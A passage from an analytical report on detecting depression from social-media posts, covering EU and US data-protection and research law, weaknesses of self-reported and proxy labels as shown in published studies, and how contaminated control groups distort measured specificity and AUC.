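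Article 9 has a separate exception for scientific research, but it applies only where an EU or national law authorises the work and protects the people concerned. Two universities in different member states may therefore face different rules for the same study. Where there is no such law, the EDPB draft points researchers to explicit consent or, in some cases, to data that people have manifestly made public.

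The draft sets out six factors that indicate genuine research, so calling a project research is not enough to qualify for the exception. Researchers can presume that a project meeting all six factors qualifies, but they have to justify the claim for any other project. The exception can cover commercial research, such as work by a company's laboratory, but may not cover a marketing office's work just because the office belongs to a university.

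Researchers who qualify may reuse data collected for another purpose without showing that the two purposes are compatible, and they may keep data for longer. If a user asks them to erase her comments, they may refuse if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Under the GDPR, they may also skip notifying each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect people in other ways, such as publishing the information the notices would have contained. A team with data from 188,596 accounts would probably argue that notifying each person would take disproportionate effort.

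In return, researchers must protect the data. Under the EDPB draft, they should use anonymised data where it would serve the purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. They may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. Depending on the risks, they may also need independent oversight, a secure computing environment or limits on what they publish. UK law also bars researchers who rely on its research provisions from using the data to make decisions about particular individuals, except in approved medical research.

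In a British study, *Deep Learning With Anaphora Resolution for the Detection of Tweeters With Depression*, Wongkoblap, Vadillo and Curcin (2021) trained a classifier on the tweets of 3,682 people, 1,983 of whom had declared that they had depression. The researchers collected only public accounts, replaced user names with a generic word and had approval from the research ethics committee of King's College London. The law requires safeguards of this kind, but an ethics committee's approval does not supply the Article 9 exception, which a team has to identify separately.

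The Common Rule, the federal regulations on human-subjects research, covers research funded or conducted by most US federal departments, and many universities apply it more widely. It does not cover research that a company pays for itself. Review boards often decide that a study of public posts involves no human subjects or is exempt.

One argument against that practice comes from the rule's wording. Since the rule's last major revision, its definition of a human subject has included someone about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information. A depression label on Ruth's brother looks like information a researcher has generated. But the rule defines private information as behaviour that people reasonably expect nobody to observe, or information they provided for a specific purpose and expect to stay private, such as a medical record. An inferred label fits neither description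 well, since he provided nothing about his health. A board could reasonably decide either way.

If a board treats the users as human subjects and finds no exemption, it can still waive consent. The main conditions are that the study poses minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without identifiable data, and the waiver does not harm the users' rights or welfare.

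### Companies in the United States

HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearing houses that process their bills, and contractors that handle data for them. It doesn't cover Reddit or an advertising company that reads Reddit, although Americans often assume it protects all information about their health. HIPAA protects a psychiatrist's note that a patient has depression, but not such a company's inference of depression from the same patient's comments. It would cover a hospital that scored its own patients' tweets and stored the results in their records.

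Some states have filled part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, covers information about a person's mental health that a company has inferred from non-health data, including by machine learning. A company must get consent to collect this information unless it needs it to provide something the person asked for, and must get a separate signed authorisation to sell it. People can sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law but doesn't give people the right to sue. Connecticut's privacy law covers data that a company uses to identify a physical or mental health condition.

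These laws are weaker for public posts. Washington's act excludes "publicly available information", which includes certain information that a company reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public. That exclusion may cover Ruth's sentence, but probably not an unpublished inference about her brother. California's attorney general took a similar view of that state's privacy law in a 2022 opinion, concluding that consumers have a right to know the inferences a business holds about them, even those drawn from public sources.

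Washington's act also excludes public-interest research if an ethics board or similar body approves, monitors and governs it. Many studies of public posts have only a letter declaring them exempt from review under federal rules, so a private university with such a letter may not qualify for the state exclusion.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' email addresses and health questionnaire answers with Facebook and other advertising companies after promising to keep them private. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Cerebral, a telehealth company that had passed on the data of nearly 3.2 million people, and obtained a ban on the company using health information for most advertising.

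Both companies had broken promises to their own customers, whereas a company that scrapes posts has made no promises to Ruth's brother. The FTC would have to show that labelling him was unfair, meaning that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that he could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by any benefits. The closest precedent is a December 2024 case against the data broker Gravy Analytics, which the FTC accused of unfairly selling sensitive characteristics, including health decisions, that it had inferred from people's movements. That case relied on phone location data, which people do not publish, so an unfairness case about public tweets would have no direct precedent.

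### The AI Act and medical-device law

Two bans in the EU's AI Act, both in force since February 2025, are relevant to depression labels. One forbids AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It covers systems that use text or any other data, but only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Labelling someone as depressed does not by itself break this ban, but using the label to target them with gambling offers late at night might. Illness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, so the person's depression would have to count as a disability, which is easier to argue for a condition lasting years than for a single short episode.

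The other ban forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply that limit to the ban. Under the guidelines, the ban would not cover an employer that scans the text of job applicants' posts for low mood, though it would cover one that infers mood from their typing rhythm, which is biometric. A court could disagree, because the ban's wording does not mention biometric data and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The employer would have to comply with the GDPR in any case.

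Whether a classifier is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. EU law covers software that the maker's instructions or advertising present as intended for diagnosing, predicting or monitoring disease. US law similarly covers products intended for diagnosing or treating disease, but excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. A company that scores people's posts and sells the scores to clinics as a sign of depression is probably selling a medical device, and will need evidence that it works. If it sells the same scores to advertisers as a "low mood segment", it probably isn't selling a medical device, and device law would not require that evidence.

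### What X and Reddit allow

The 2025 version of X's developer rules forbids developers to "derive or infer" a user's health or to store such an inference. It permits aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as usernames. Read literally, the rules bar universities and advertisers alike from labelling any individual account with a health condition, but allow estimates of how common depression is.

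Reddit's 2023 terms for its data service give developers no right to train a machine-learning model on users' content without the express permission of whoever holds the rights to it. Users keep the rights to their own comments, which suggests that a team would need to ask Ruth before training on hers. Both companies can change their terms at any time, so a team should save a copy of the version in force on the day it collects the data.

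Breaking a platform's terms is usually a contract matter, and the platform can cut off access or sue. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public pages probably does not violate federal anti-hacking law. Platform terms restrict outsiders more than the platform itself, which already holds the posts. As SCL noted, a social network can easily obtain posts for analysis, although data-protection law still applies to it.

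Platforms cannot always use their terms to refuse researchers access to data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, such as X, to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks in the EU, including risks to users' mental well-being. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing this access. Researchers who obtain data this way still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

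### A university and an advertiser label the same accounts

Suppose a university in the EU and a company selling sleep aids each collect posts from the same 10,000 X accounts and run the same classifier. The university wants to study how language changes before an episode of depression, and the company wants to find customers. If the classifier performs as in the earlier table of 100 users, it flags 2,500 people, 1,800 of them wrongly. All 2,500 labels are health data, and the other 7,500 probably are too, because "not depressed" also describes someone's health.

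| Rules | University | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Possible under national research law, with safeguards | Explicit consent, in practice |
| US Common Rule | Applies if a US federal agency funds the study | Does not apply |
| Washington's health-data act | Excludes research that a board approves and monitors | Consent, unless the public-information exclusion applies |
| EU AI Act | Exempts systems built solely for research | Bans harmful exploitation of a vulnerability |
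| Medical-device law | Applies if the university offers the tool for diagnosis | Unlikely to apply without a medical purpose |
| X's developer rules | Forbid labels on individual accounts | Forbid labels on individual accounts |

The university has a workable route through European law if it finds a provision in national law that covers research and does not use the labels to make decisions about individuals. Its main obstacle is X's contract, unless it qualifies for access under the Digital Services Act. The advertiser would need each person's explicit consent to a depression label, and few people would give it. Even with consent, it could not use the labels to target advertisements on X in the EU, because the Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data.

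The advertiser has more freedom outside Europe. For users in a US state with no law on inferred health data, its main legal risks are breaching X's terms and facing an FTC claim that the practice is unfair, which is an untested argument. But X accounts often give no reliable location. If the advertiser cannot tell which of the 10,000 people live in Dublin, Seattle or Houston, it has to follow the strictest rules for all of them or accept that it is probably breaking the law for some.

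The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a German credit-scoring agency, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells depression scores to an insurer, if the insurer relies heavily on them to refuse cover.

If the university gives its 2,500 flagged accounts to the advertiser, the research provisions protect neither of them, because selling sleep aids is not research. If it shares only the trained classifier, the law is less clear. The EDPB said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators would have to examine whether anyone could extract users' data from it. Even if they found the model anonymous, the advertiser would create new health data each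 time it labelled another account, and would need its own exception under Article 9 to do so.

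## Deciding who counts as diagnosed

A team with a lawful way to use people's posts still has to decide which of those people have depression. That decision limits what the classifier can learn. If the accounts labelled "depressed" belong to people who talk a lot about depression, the classifier will learn to recognise frequent talk about depression, and it will still score well on a test set labelled the same way.

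Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed how 75 studies published between 2013 and 2018 had identified their positive cases. About half of the studies were on depression. Only one used diagnosis codes from medical records, though in at least one other, clinicians interviewed the people concerned. Seventeen used self-disclosure. Thirty-three studies accepted their first labels without further checks, while 40 combined two methods and two combined three. Chancellor and De Choudhury found no study that discussed which method was appropriate for establishing that the label captured the illness.

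| Source of the label | Studies using it | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a forum, following an account, using a hashtag | 25 | Very low | Labels relatives, professionals and campaigners as ill |
| Self-reported diagnosis | 17 | Low | Picks up jokes, quotations and past illness |
| Somebody reads the posts | 27 | Depends on who reads | Readers see only what the user chose to post |
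| Screening questionnaire | 14 | Moderate, since users must take part | Picks up general distress |
| Diagnosis codes in medical records | 1 | High | Misses people who never saw a clinician |

Fewer studies searched for keywords, reused labels from older datasets, or looked for the accounts of people named in news reports as having died by suicide.

### Forums, questionnaires and medical records

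A short program can list everyone who has posted in a depression forum, but the list will also include worried parents, partners, students and people running awareness campaigns. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, collected users from themed communities on the Chinese platform Weibo and looked for posts that mentioned a diagnosis, psychiatric medication, treatment or having the condition. In the depression communities, 19.4% of users had written such a post, so a team that labels every member as depressed lacks explicit evidence for about four in five. Those users may well be depressed, because many people join a forum without ever mentioning a diagnosis.

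A questionnaire requires users to cooperate, and the team usually has to pay them, but everyone answers the same questions, including people who have never seen a doctor. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, warn that some questionnaires meant to measure depression may partly measure anxiety or general distress, and that some respondents tend to agree with whatever a form suggests. A questionnaire's accuracy also depends on where it is used. The PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form designed for family doctors, has low specificity and positive predictive value in psychiatric clinics, where most patients have some kind of distress.

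Shani and Stade also recommend keeping the full score instead of splitting people into "depressed" and "not depressed", because mild symptoms below the diagnostic threshold can still impair people's lives. The 2019 to 2021 collections from eRisk, a series of research competitions on detecting risk from online posts, make this possible because their labels are users' own answers to the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory. eRisk divides the total score into minimal (0–9), mild (10–18), moderate (19–29) and severe (30–63). A one-point change in a single answer can move someone from mild to moderate, but a team with the full score can see how small the change is.

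Even a good questionnaire label can be hard to match to posts, since users don't write about every symptom. Manduru and Domeniconi point out that earlier systems generally had to predict all 21 answers, so they treated a lack of evidence for a symptom as evidence that the user did not have it. They suggest that in a clinic somebody could ask the patient about the missing items instead.

Medical records are the only source in the table guaranteed to come from clinicians who have met the patient. To use them, a team needs a cooperating health service and patients willing to link their records to their accounts. The one study in the review that used them looked for depression codes in patients' records and analysed the same people's Facebook posts. Records leave out people who have never sought help, so a team may count an undiagnosed person as healthy. A code also records what a clinician concluded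 on a particular date, perhaps after a short appointment. Shani and Stade consider the best available standard to be a structured or semi-structured interview, in which a clinician works through set questions and can follow up on the answers. They concede that few computational projects can afford enough of these interviews.

### How a text pattern goes wrong

Most teams that collect self-reported diagnoses start with a text pattern, a rule that tells a program which phrases to look for. A search for "I was diagnosed with depression" finds Ruth's comment. It would also find every one of these invented sentences:

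| Sentence | Problem |
|---|---|
| "My team is so bad I was diagnosed with depression at half-time." | Joke |
| "'I was diagnosed with depression at 19,' the singer told reporters." | Quotation |
| "My son just texted me: I was diagnosed with depression." | A relative's illness |
| "I was diagnosed with depression by an online quiz." | Self-diagnosis |
| "I was diagnosed with depression in 2009 and have been well for years." | Past illness |
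| "Everyone assumes I was diagnosed with depression, but it was my thyroid." | Denial |

Stricter rules can remove many posts that contain a diagnosis phrase but don't clearly report the writer's own diagnosis. In *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit users' histories and found 12,724 posts that contained both a first-person diagnosis phrase and the name of a condition. They then kept only those whose writers explicitly said the condition was their own, and excluded posts that expressed doubt or denial, quoted somebody else or only described symptoms. That left 4,679 posts, or 37%.

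The team wanted to compare eight conditions, so it needed authors with exactly one of them. Of 1,881 authors who had enough earlier posts, it dropped 977 because their disclosure named several of the conditions and 39 because they sounded unsure. After a further check, 739 remained. These exclusions make the comparison cleaner, but mental disorders often occur together, so the remaining authors are a simpler group than people with these diagnoses in general.

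For 241 of the 739 authors, the team found an earlier disclosure than the one its first search had identified, so the date of a disclosure is a poor guide to when the person became ill or was diagnosed. Ma and colleagues use it only as a fixed point for arranging the author's other posts, and do not treat any of the diagnoses as verified. A rule about wording cannot detect users who lie or who remember a doctor's passing remark about low mood as a diagnosis.

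### What clinicians can tell from tweets

One remedy is to have clinicians read the matching posts. In *A Collaborative Approach to Identifying Social Media Markers of Schizophrenia*, Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2017) searched Twitter for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with schizophrenia", found 15,504 users and drew 671 of them at random. A psychiatrist and another mental-health clinician read each person's disclosure along with the ten tweets before it and the ten after.

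The clinicians judged 146 disclosures genuine (22%) and 424 not genuine (63%), and could not decide about the other 101. One rejected tweet joked that Twitter lets people talk to themselves without getting a diagnosis. Another repeated a headline about a prisoner facing execution, and a third came from a student whose article on schizophrenia had been accepted for a class presentation. The clinicians first judged each case separately and then settled their differences. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but this figure excludes the "maybe" cases, where most of the disagreement arose.

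By this reading, a team that accepted every match would have mislabelled at least 63% of its positive cases. The share for depression could be quite different. The search phrases included "I think I have schizophrenia", which does not claim a diagnosis, and "my schizophrenia", which people often use as a figure of speech. A search limited to "I was diagnosed with depression" would probably find fewer jokes, but someone would have to read a sample of the matches to check.

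Birnbaum and colleagues trained a classifier on the 146 genuine cases and an equal number of random users. Its average AUC on held-out parts of the same data was 0.88. The classifier and the clinicians then each assessed 100 new users. The classifier flagged 51, but the clinicians accepted only 14 of those as genuine, a precision of 0.27. The classifier also missed four users whom the clinicians accepted.

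The clinicians could judge whether a disclosure sounded sincere, but not whether its author had schizophrenia. They rejected a tweet from someone whose parents were convinced that their child had the condition. The tweet doesn't report a diagnosis, but it might be more worrying than some of the tweets that passed, and a clinician who heard it in a consulting room would ask what the parents had noticed. Birnbaum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confirm a diagnosis from Twitter without the person's psychiatric history.

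### A test on people with a clinical diagnosis

Several of the same researchers later tested labels from Twitter against people whom clinicians had assessed. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained three classifiers, each on a different common proxy signal for schizophrenia. For the first, they treated 861 followers of a support organisation's Twitter account as having the condition. For the second, they used 412 people who had reported a diagnosis, and for the third, 153 whose reports psychiatrists had judged genuine after reading the surrounding tweets. Each group had its own control group of Twitter users with similar account activity.

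Ernala and colleagues also recruited 88 patients aged 15 to 35 from psychiatric departments and 55 healthy volunteers whom clinicians had screened for mental illness. The patients' diagnoses came from a structured interview and other clinical assessments. All of the participants agreed to share a complete Facebook or Twitter archive. They trained a fourth classifier on 80% of the participants and kept the remaining 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers for the test. All four classifiers relied on how often a person used common words and short phrases and how often their words fell into psychological categories such as anger or sadness.

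| Labels used in training | AUC on similar data | AUC on the 29 assessed people | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy people flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-reported diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-report judged genuine by clinicians | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier with the best score on its own kind of data did worst on the patients. Its AUC of 0.20 means it gave the healthy person the higher score in about 144 of the 180 possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person. Having clinicians check the self-reports improved the classifier only to the level of chance. That classifier found more patients than the one trained on clinical diagnoses, but it also flagged eight of the nine healthy people.

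The words the classifiers relied on help explain the failure. People who follow a schizophrenia charity write about "mental health", "illness" and "stigma", and the first classifier learned to look for those words. The patients seldom used them. One healthy volunteer did, for example when asking whether something was bad for their mental health, and was flagged. The same classifier associated swearing with controls, so it missed a patient who swore a lot. The third classifier missed another patient, who posted mostly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned from the proxy signals to recognise people who speak openly about schizophrenia and look for support online.

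The test has serious limits, including its small size of 20 patients and nine controls. A standard formula for sampling error puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.28 to 0.74 for the AUC of 0.51, and roughly 0.67 to 0.97 for the AUC of 0.82. The true gap between those two classifiers could be much smaller than the gap in the table.

The classifiers' training data also differed in more than the labels. The three proxy classifiers learned from public tweets, whereas 99% of the posts from the patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook, and the patients' accounts were mostly private. A classifier can lose accuracy when it is applied to posts from another platform. The fourth classifier did not have this problem, since its training and test data came from the same recruitment effort.

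Ernala and colleagues tried to rule out a platform effect by comparing numerical summaries of the language on the two sites, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers, and the researchers treated the platforms as equivalent. These scores are weak reassurance, because the tweets of the charity's followers scored 0.91 for similarity to the patients' posts on a closely related measure, and the classifier trained on those tweets still failed completely.

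The study is also about schizophrenia, and its patients were all in treatment within a single health-care system, so it gives no estimate of how far a depression classifier's performance would fall. It is still a strong reason to distrust a high AUC obtained only on people labelled by the same proxy signal. A depression project cannot assume that its own classifier would do better on patients until somebody has tested it on them.

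### When the diagnosis is old

A true self-report may not describe the person at other times. Ruth wrote in a comment that she was diagnosed last spring. If the team labels all three years of her comments as the writing of a depressed person, the label will cover everything she wrote before she fell ill. If the team collects her comments again in 2031 and keeps the label, the label may also cover years in which she was well.

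Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, examined how long such a label stays useful. They used a widely used set of Twitter accounts from a 2015 research competition. Experts had judged the depression disclosures in these accounts authentic. Harrigian and Dredze gathered the accounts' tweets up to 2021, when the disclosures were more than five years old. For a random sample of users, an annotator read up to 30 of each user's tweets from a given period and looked for evidence of depression, mainly the nine DSM-5 symptoms or an explicit mention of living with the illness.

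| Period | Users read | At least some evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 215 | 76% | 63% |
| 2015–2018 | 107 | 45% | 26% |
| 2018–2021 | 79 | 39% | 20% |

The decline in these figures is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but its exact size is uncertain, and it doesn't show that half the users recovered. The annotator was a doctoral student in computer science, not a clinician, and saw only the tweets that had done most to raise a classifier's estimate of depression, so would have missed evidence elsewhere in a person's history. When two other people with training in computational psychology assessed some of the same users, agreement was only fair to moderate, at 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. They disagreed in particular about how much weight to give displays of emotion. Agreement on whether someone's depression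 was in remission was lower, at 0.36.

Classifier performance fell only slightly as the evidence of current depression declined. Harrigian and Dredze trained and tested a separate classifier within each period, and the AUC was 0.71 for the first, 0.66 for the second and 0.68 for the third. If the classifiers had been detecting current depression, their performance should have fallen much further. The annotator may have missed signs that the classifiers could use, but Harrigian and Dredze were more concerned that the classifiers might be partly detecting lasting traits of people who disclose a diagnosis.

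They had already found an unusual number of fan accounts in the depression group, for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, apparently because fans at the time were discussing young celebrities' mental health. The group also contained many automatic tweets announcing how many followers a user had gained, while the control group had an unusual number of daily horoscopes. A classifier trained on the unfiltered data could have raised the depression scores of fan accounts and lowered those of people who posted horoscopes.

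Harrigian and Dredze filtered out such tweets by keyword before measuring the AUCs above, but other differences are harder to filter. People in the depression group were unusually willing to discuss sex, family conflict and drug use in public. This may be related to depression, but it may equally be that people who are comfortable telling strangers about a psychiatric diagnosis are also comfortable sharing other private matters. A classifier that relies on this openness will miss depressed people who are reserved.

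A team can reduce the problem of old labels by recording the date of the diagnosis where the user gives one and using only posts from around that time. Ruth's "last spring" is precise enough for this, but many disclosures give no date. Harrigian and Dredze also recommend recording any other psychiatric diagnoses, since some users in their sample later reported a different condition.

### Language models as filters

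Recent projects use language models for much of the reading, since these can use context that a fixed phrase ignores. *ReDepress* (Agarwal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset for predicting relapse, the return of depression after recovery. The researchers searched ten years of Reddit posts, using text patterns to find members of a depression forum who had reported a diagnosis. A small language model removed posts that did not mention a mental-health problem, and a larger one checked the results because small models are more prone to making things up. Two of the researchers then read the remaining histories and built a timeline for each user, starting from a post that indicated recovery. Three clinical psychologists decided which users had relapsed. The dataset has 204 people, 83 with a relapse and 121 without.

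The psychologists assessed posts, not users, so a reader could easily misunderstand Agarwal and colleagues' description of the dataset as "clinically validated". Users counted as not having relapsed if their posts over the following year and a half showed no sign of relapse, so this group would include anyone who became ill again and stopped posting. This could happen often, because many respondents in the British survey by Ford and colleagues said they posted less when their mood was very low.

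Jin and colleagues used a language model to pick out Weibo posts that gave explicit evidence of a condition. To check the model's choices, three researchers read 100 posts it had accepted and 100 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. They agreed with the model on 88 of the accepted posts and found 18 rejected posts that it should have accepted. Jin and colleagues therefore report a precision of 88% and a recall of 83%.

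The precision figure is useful, but the recall figure is probably too high because it was calculated from equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. Suppose the model accepts 1,000 posts and rejects 9,000, with the same error rates. It would then find 880 genuine disclosures and miss 1,620, a recall of 35%. Missed posts matter less if users disclose repeatedly, since one accepted post is enough to label someone, but more if a team treats everyone without an accepted post as healthy, which Jin and colleagues did not do.

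Most of the model's wrong acceptances were educational posts or posts by people caring for someone else, especially in the autism communities. The project's rules add to this problem. For autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which usually appear in childhood, the rules accept a report by a family member, so a mother who writes about her autistic son becomes an "identified positive" for autism herself. The autism group's language is consistent with this. Compared with controls, its members used many more words for family and, in translation, more "she" and "he", but hardly more "I". A classifier trained on these labels could learn to identify parents of autistic children. The depression labels avoid this problem because the rules accept only first-person disclosures for that condition.

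Another Weibo dataset, SWDD, shows how easily people can misread a label. It contains 3,711 users labelled as depressed, 19,526 controls and a separate field called "self_reported". *WPG-MoE* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reported many errors in that field. The field divides the users labelled as depressed into 1,434 who had disclosed their condition and 2,277 who had not; it does not separate depressed users from controls.

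After reviewing users individually, Li and colleagues moved 399 people from the non-disclosing group to the disclosing group, because their posts contained a clear first-person disclosure, and moved 16 the other way. This left 1,817 users in the disclosing group and 1,894 in the non-disclosing group. The audit did not test the diagnosis of depression, and it moved nobody between the depressed group and the controls, so the 399 corrections, 17.5% of the users originally marked as not disclosing, are not an error rate for that diagnosis. The audit found that about half of the "depressed" users in SWDD never clearly disclosed a condition in the posts that the dataset retains. Anyone training on the dataset needs to find out what the label is based on for those users.

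Li and colleagues also asked human annotators to sort 360 users labelled as depressed, from SWDD and two English-language datasets, by the kind of evidence in their posts. The annotators found that 170 had mainly disclosed a diagnosis or treatment, 96 had repeatedly described symptoms without such a disclosure, and 26 had posted too little reliable evidence to judge. Existing classifiers did better on the first two groups than on people who had written only a few alarming posts. A test set of self-reports therefore contains many of the easier cases, and a classifier's score on it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would find someone like Ruth's brother, who has never disclosed anything.

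### When a self-report is good enough

There are strong practical reasons to use self-reports. Ernala and colleagues needed help from several psychiatric departments to get data from 88 patients, while a search for a few phrases can find thousands of users in a day. These searches also find people missing from hospital samples, such as someone who was diagnosed by a family doctor years ago and has had no treatment since. Self-reports, though unverified, are also more direct evidence than forum membership because the user states her own diagnosis.

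Self-reports also agree with clinical findings to some extent. About three-quarters of the users in the 2015 Twitter dataset showed evidence of depression around the time of their disclosure. Birnbaum and colleagues found that users with apparently genuine disclosures of schizophrenia used more first-person pronouns and more words about the body and health than controls did. Earlier studies of patients' speech and writing had found the same. But Shani and Stade cite research in which people's reports of a past depression diagnosis agreed only modestly with diagnostic interviews. People in such studies are answering a researcher's direct question, so jokes and quotations can't explain the mismatch.

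Whether self-reported diagnoses are good enough depends on what a team wants to claim. After researchers remove jokes and quotations, self-reports can support the claim that people who publicly report a depression diagnosis write differently from people who don't. They can also show how these people's posts differ before and after the disclosure, which is how Ma and colleagues use them. Neither conclusion extends to people who keep a diagnosis private. Ernala and colleagues also suggest using self-reports to find people to invite to a clinical study. A false self-report does little harm there, because a clinician will assess the person before anyone relies on the label.

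Self-reports do not support the claim that a classifier can detect depression in people who haven't disclosed it, or that it could help a clinician make a diagnosis. They are also not enough to estimate how common depression is, because willingness to disclose varies between communities, and a group that talks less about mental illness would appear healthier than it is.

A team that wants to make one of these stronger claims can check some of its labels rather than replace them all. Shani and Stade suggest comparing the proxy signal with an established clinical measure in part of the sample. A team with 5,000 self-reports might conduct diagnostic interviews with 200 of those users. If 120 of them currently met the criteria for depression, the team could estimate that about 60% of its labels were correct for current illness, give or take about seven percentage points. The estimate would be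 less reliable if the users who agreed to an interview differed from those who didn't. The team also wouldn't know how many of the controls were ill, because it would have interviewed only users labelled as depressed.

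## Choosing a comparison group that may contain undiagnosed people

The users a research team treats as free of depression need as much scrutiny as those it labels depressed. Someone who has never mentioned their health online would qualify for many control groups but could still be depressed.

### Why silence is weak evidence of health

In *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, Brody and Hughes (2025) found that 13.1% of people aged 12 and over in a US national survey from 2021 to 2023 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. The share was 19.2% among 12- to 19-year-olds and 8.7% among people aged 60 and over. Only 39.3% of the high scorers had received counselling or therapy in the past year. A team that picks 1,000 Americans aged 12 and over at random should expect about 130 of them to score this high, although a high score is not a diagnosis.

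Many of these people have no diagnosis to disclose. In a sample of hospital outpatients described in *Prevalence of Undiagnosed Depression and Its Sociodemographic and Clinical Correlates*, 44.8% of those who scored 10 or more had never received a diagnosis of depression, although all of them were already seeing doctors. The gap is wider in Latvia's national data, where surveys imply at least 115,000 cases but the health service's register listed 10,737 patients in 2021, according to *Point prevalence and sex-specific associated factors of depression in Latvian general population* (2023). Some of the people missing from the register may have had treatment that it doesn't cover, so the gap is not an exact count of undiagnosed cases.

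Diagnosed people also contaminate a control group if they don't disclose their diagnosis, and most never post a sentence like Ruth's. Contamination in a randomly chosen control group is therefore likely to be close to the full prevalence of depression, not just the prevalence of undiagnosed depression. It is higher still if the team's label means "has ever had depression", because people who have recovered also count.

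### Where studies get their controls

Chancellor and De Choudhury also recorded how the 75 studies in their 2020 review chose controls. The counts add up to more than 75 because some studies combined methods.

| Source of controls | Studies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users checked for the absence of the condition | 29 | Only as good as the check |
| Random users of the platform | 23 | Includes depressed people at roughly the platform's usual rate |
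| Users who have not disclosed a condition | 22 | Includes people who are ill and silent |
| Users matched to the labelled group | 8 | Equal only on the traits the team matched |
| Controls from another source | 3 | Inherits the other source's errors |

The largest category covers two very different checks. In some studies, volunteers filled in a screening questionnaire and the low scorers became controls. In others, an expert read users' posts to check that they contained no diagnosis or worrying symptoms, and Ruth's brother would pass that check.

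Even a questionnaire leaves some doubt, because its cut-off affects who falls into each group. De Choudhury and her co-authors chose the stricter cut-off in 2013, so anyone who scored between 16 and 21 counted as a control. A team can leave out people with middling scores, but it then tests its classifier only on clear cases, which are easier to tell apart than the people the classifier would be used on.

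### What contamination does to the measured scores

Suppose a control group has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are depressed, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Controls | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not depressed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The team sees only the bottom row. It counts all 170 flagged controls as false alarms and reports a specificity of 83%, although nearly half of those flags are correct. In general, the observed false-positive rate is the share of controls who are depressed times the sensitivity, plus the share who are not depressed times the true false-positive rate. Here that is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive this relation and show how to invert it,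 so a team that knows the share of controls who are depressed can recover the true rate of 10%.

Wrong labels in the depressed group lower the measured sensitivity in the same way. If the classifier flags 80% of users who are depressed and 10% of users who are not, and 10% of the users labelled as depressed are not depressed, its measured sensitivity is 73% instead of 80%.

Both kinds of error also affect the AUC, which compares pairs of one labelled user and one control. Suppose the true AUC is 0.90 and 10% of each group belongs in the other. A pair can then have both users in the correct group, one in the wrong group, or both in the wrong group.

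| Pair of one labelled user and one control | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled user scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| One label is wrong, so both people are depressed or neither is | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Both labels are wrong | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Multiplying across and adding up gives 0.729 + 0.090 + 0.001 = 0.82. The general formula is

observed AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5),

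where a is the share of labelled users who are not depressed and b is the share of controls who are. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove an equivalent version. With a and b both at 0.1, even a perfect classifier would score only 0.90.

Contamination harms training less than it harms measurement. Menon and colleagues point out that, because the observed AUC rises and falls with the true AUC, the classifier that ranks people best by the faulty labels also ranks them best by the true ones. However, the team needs more data, especially as a + b approaches 1, at which point the labels carry no information.

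### When the hidden cases are different people

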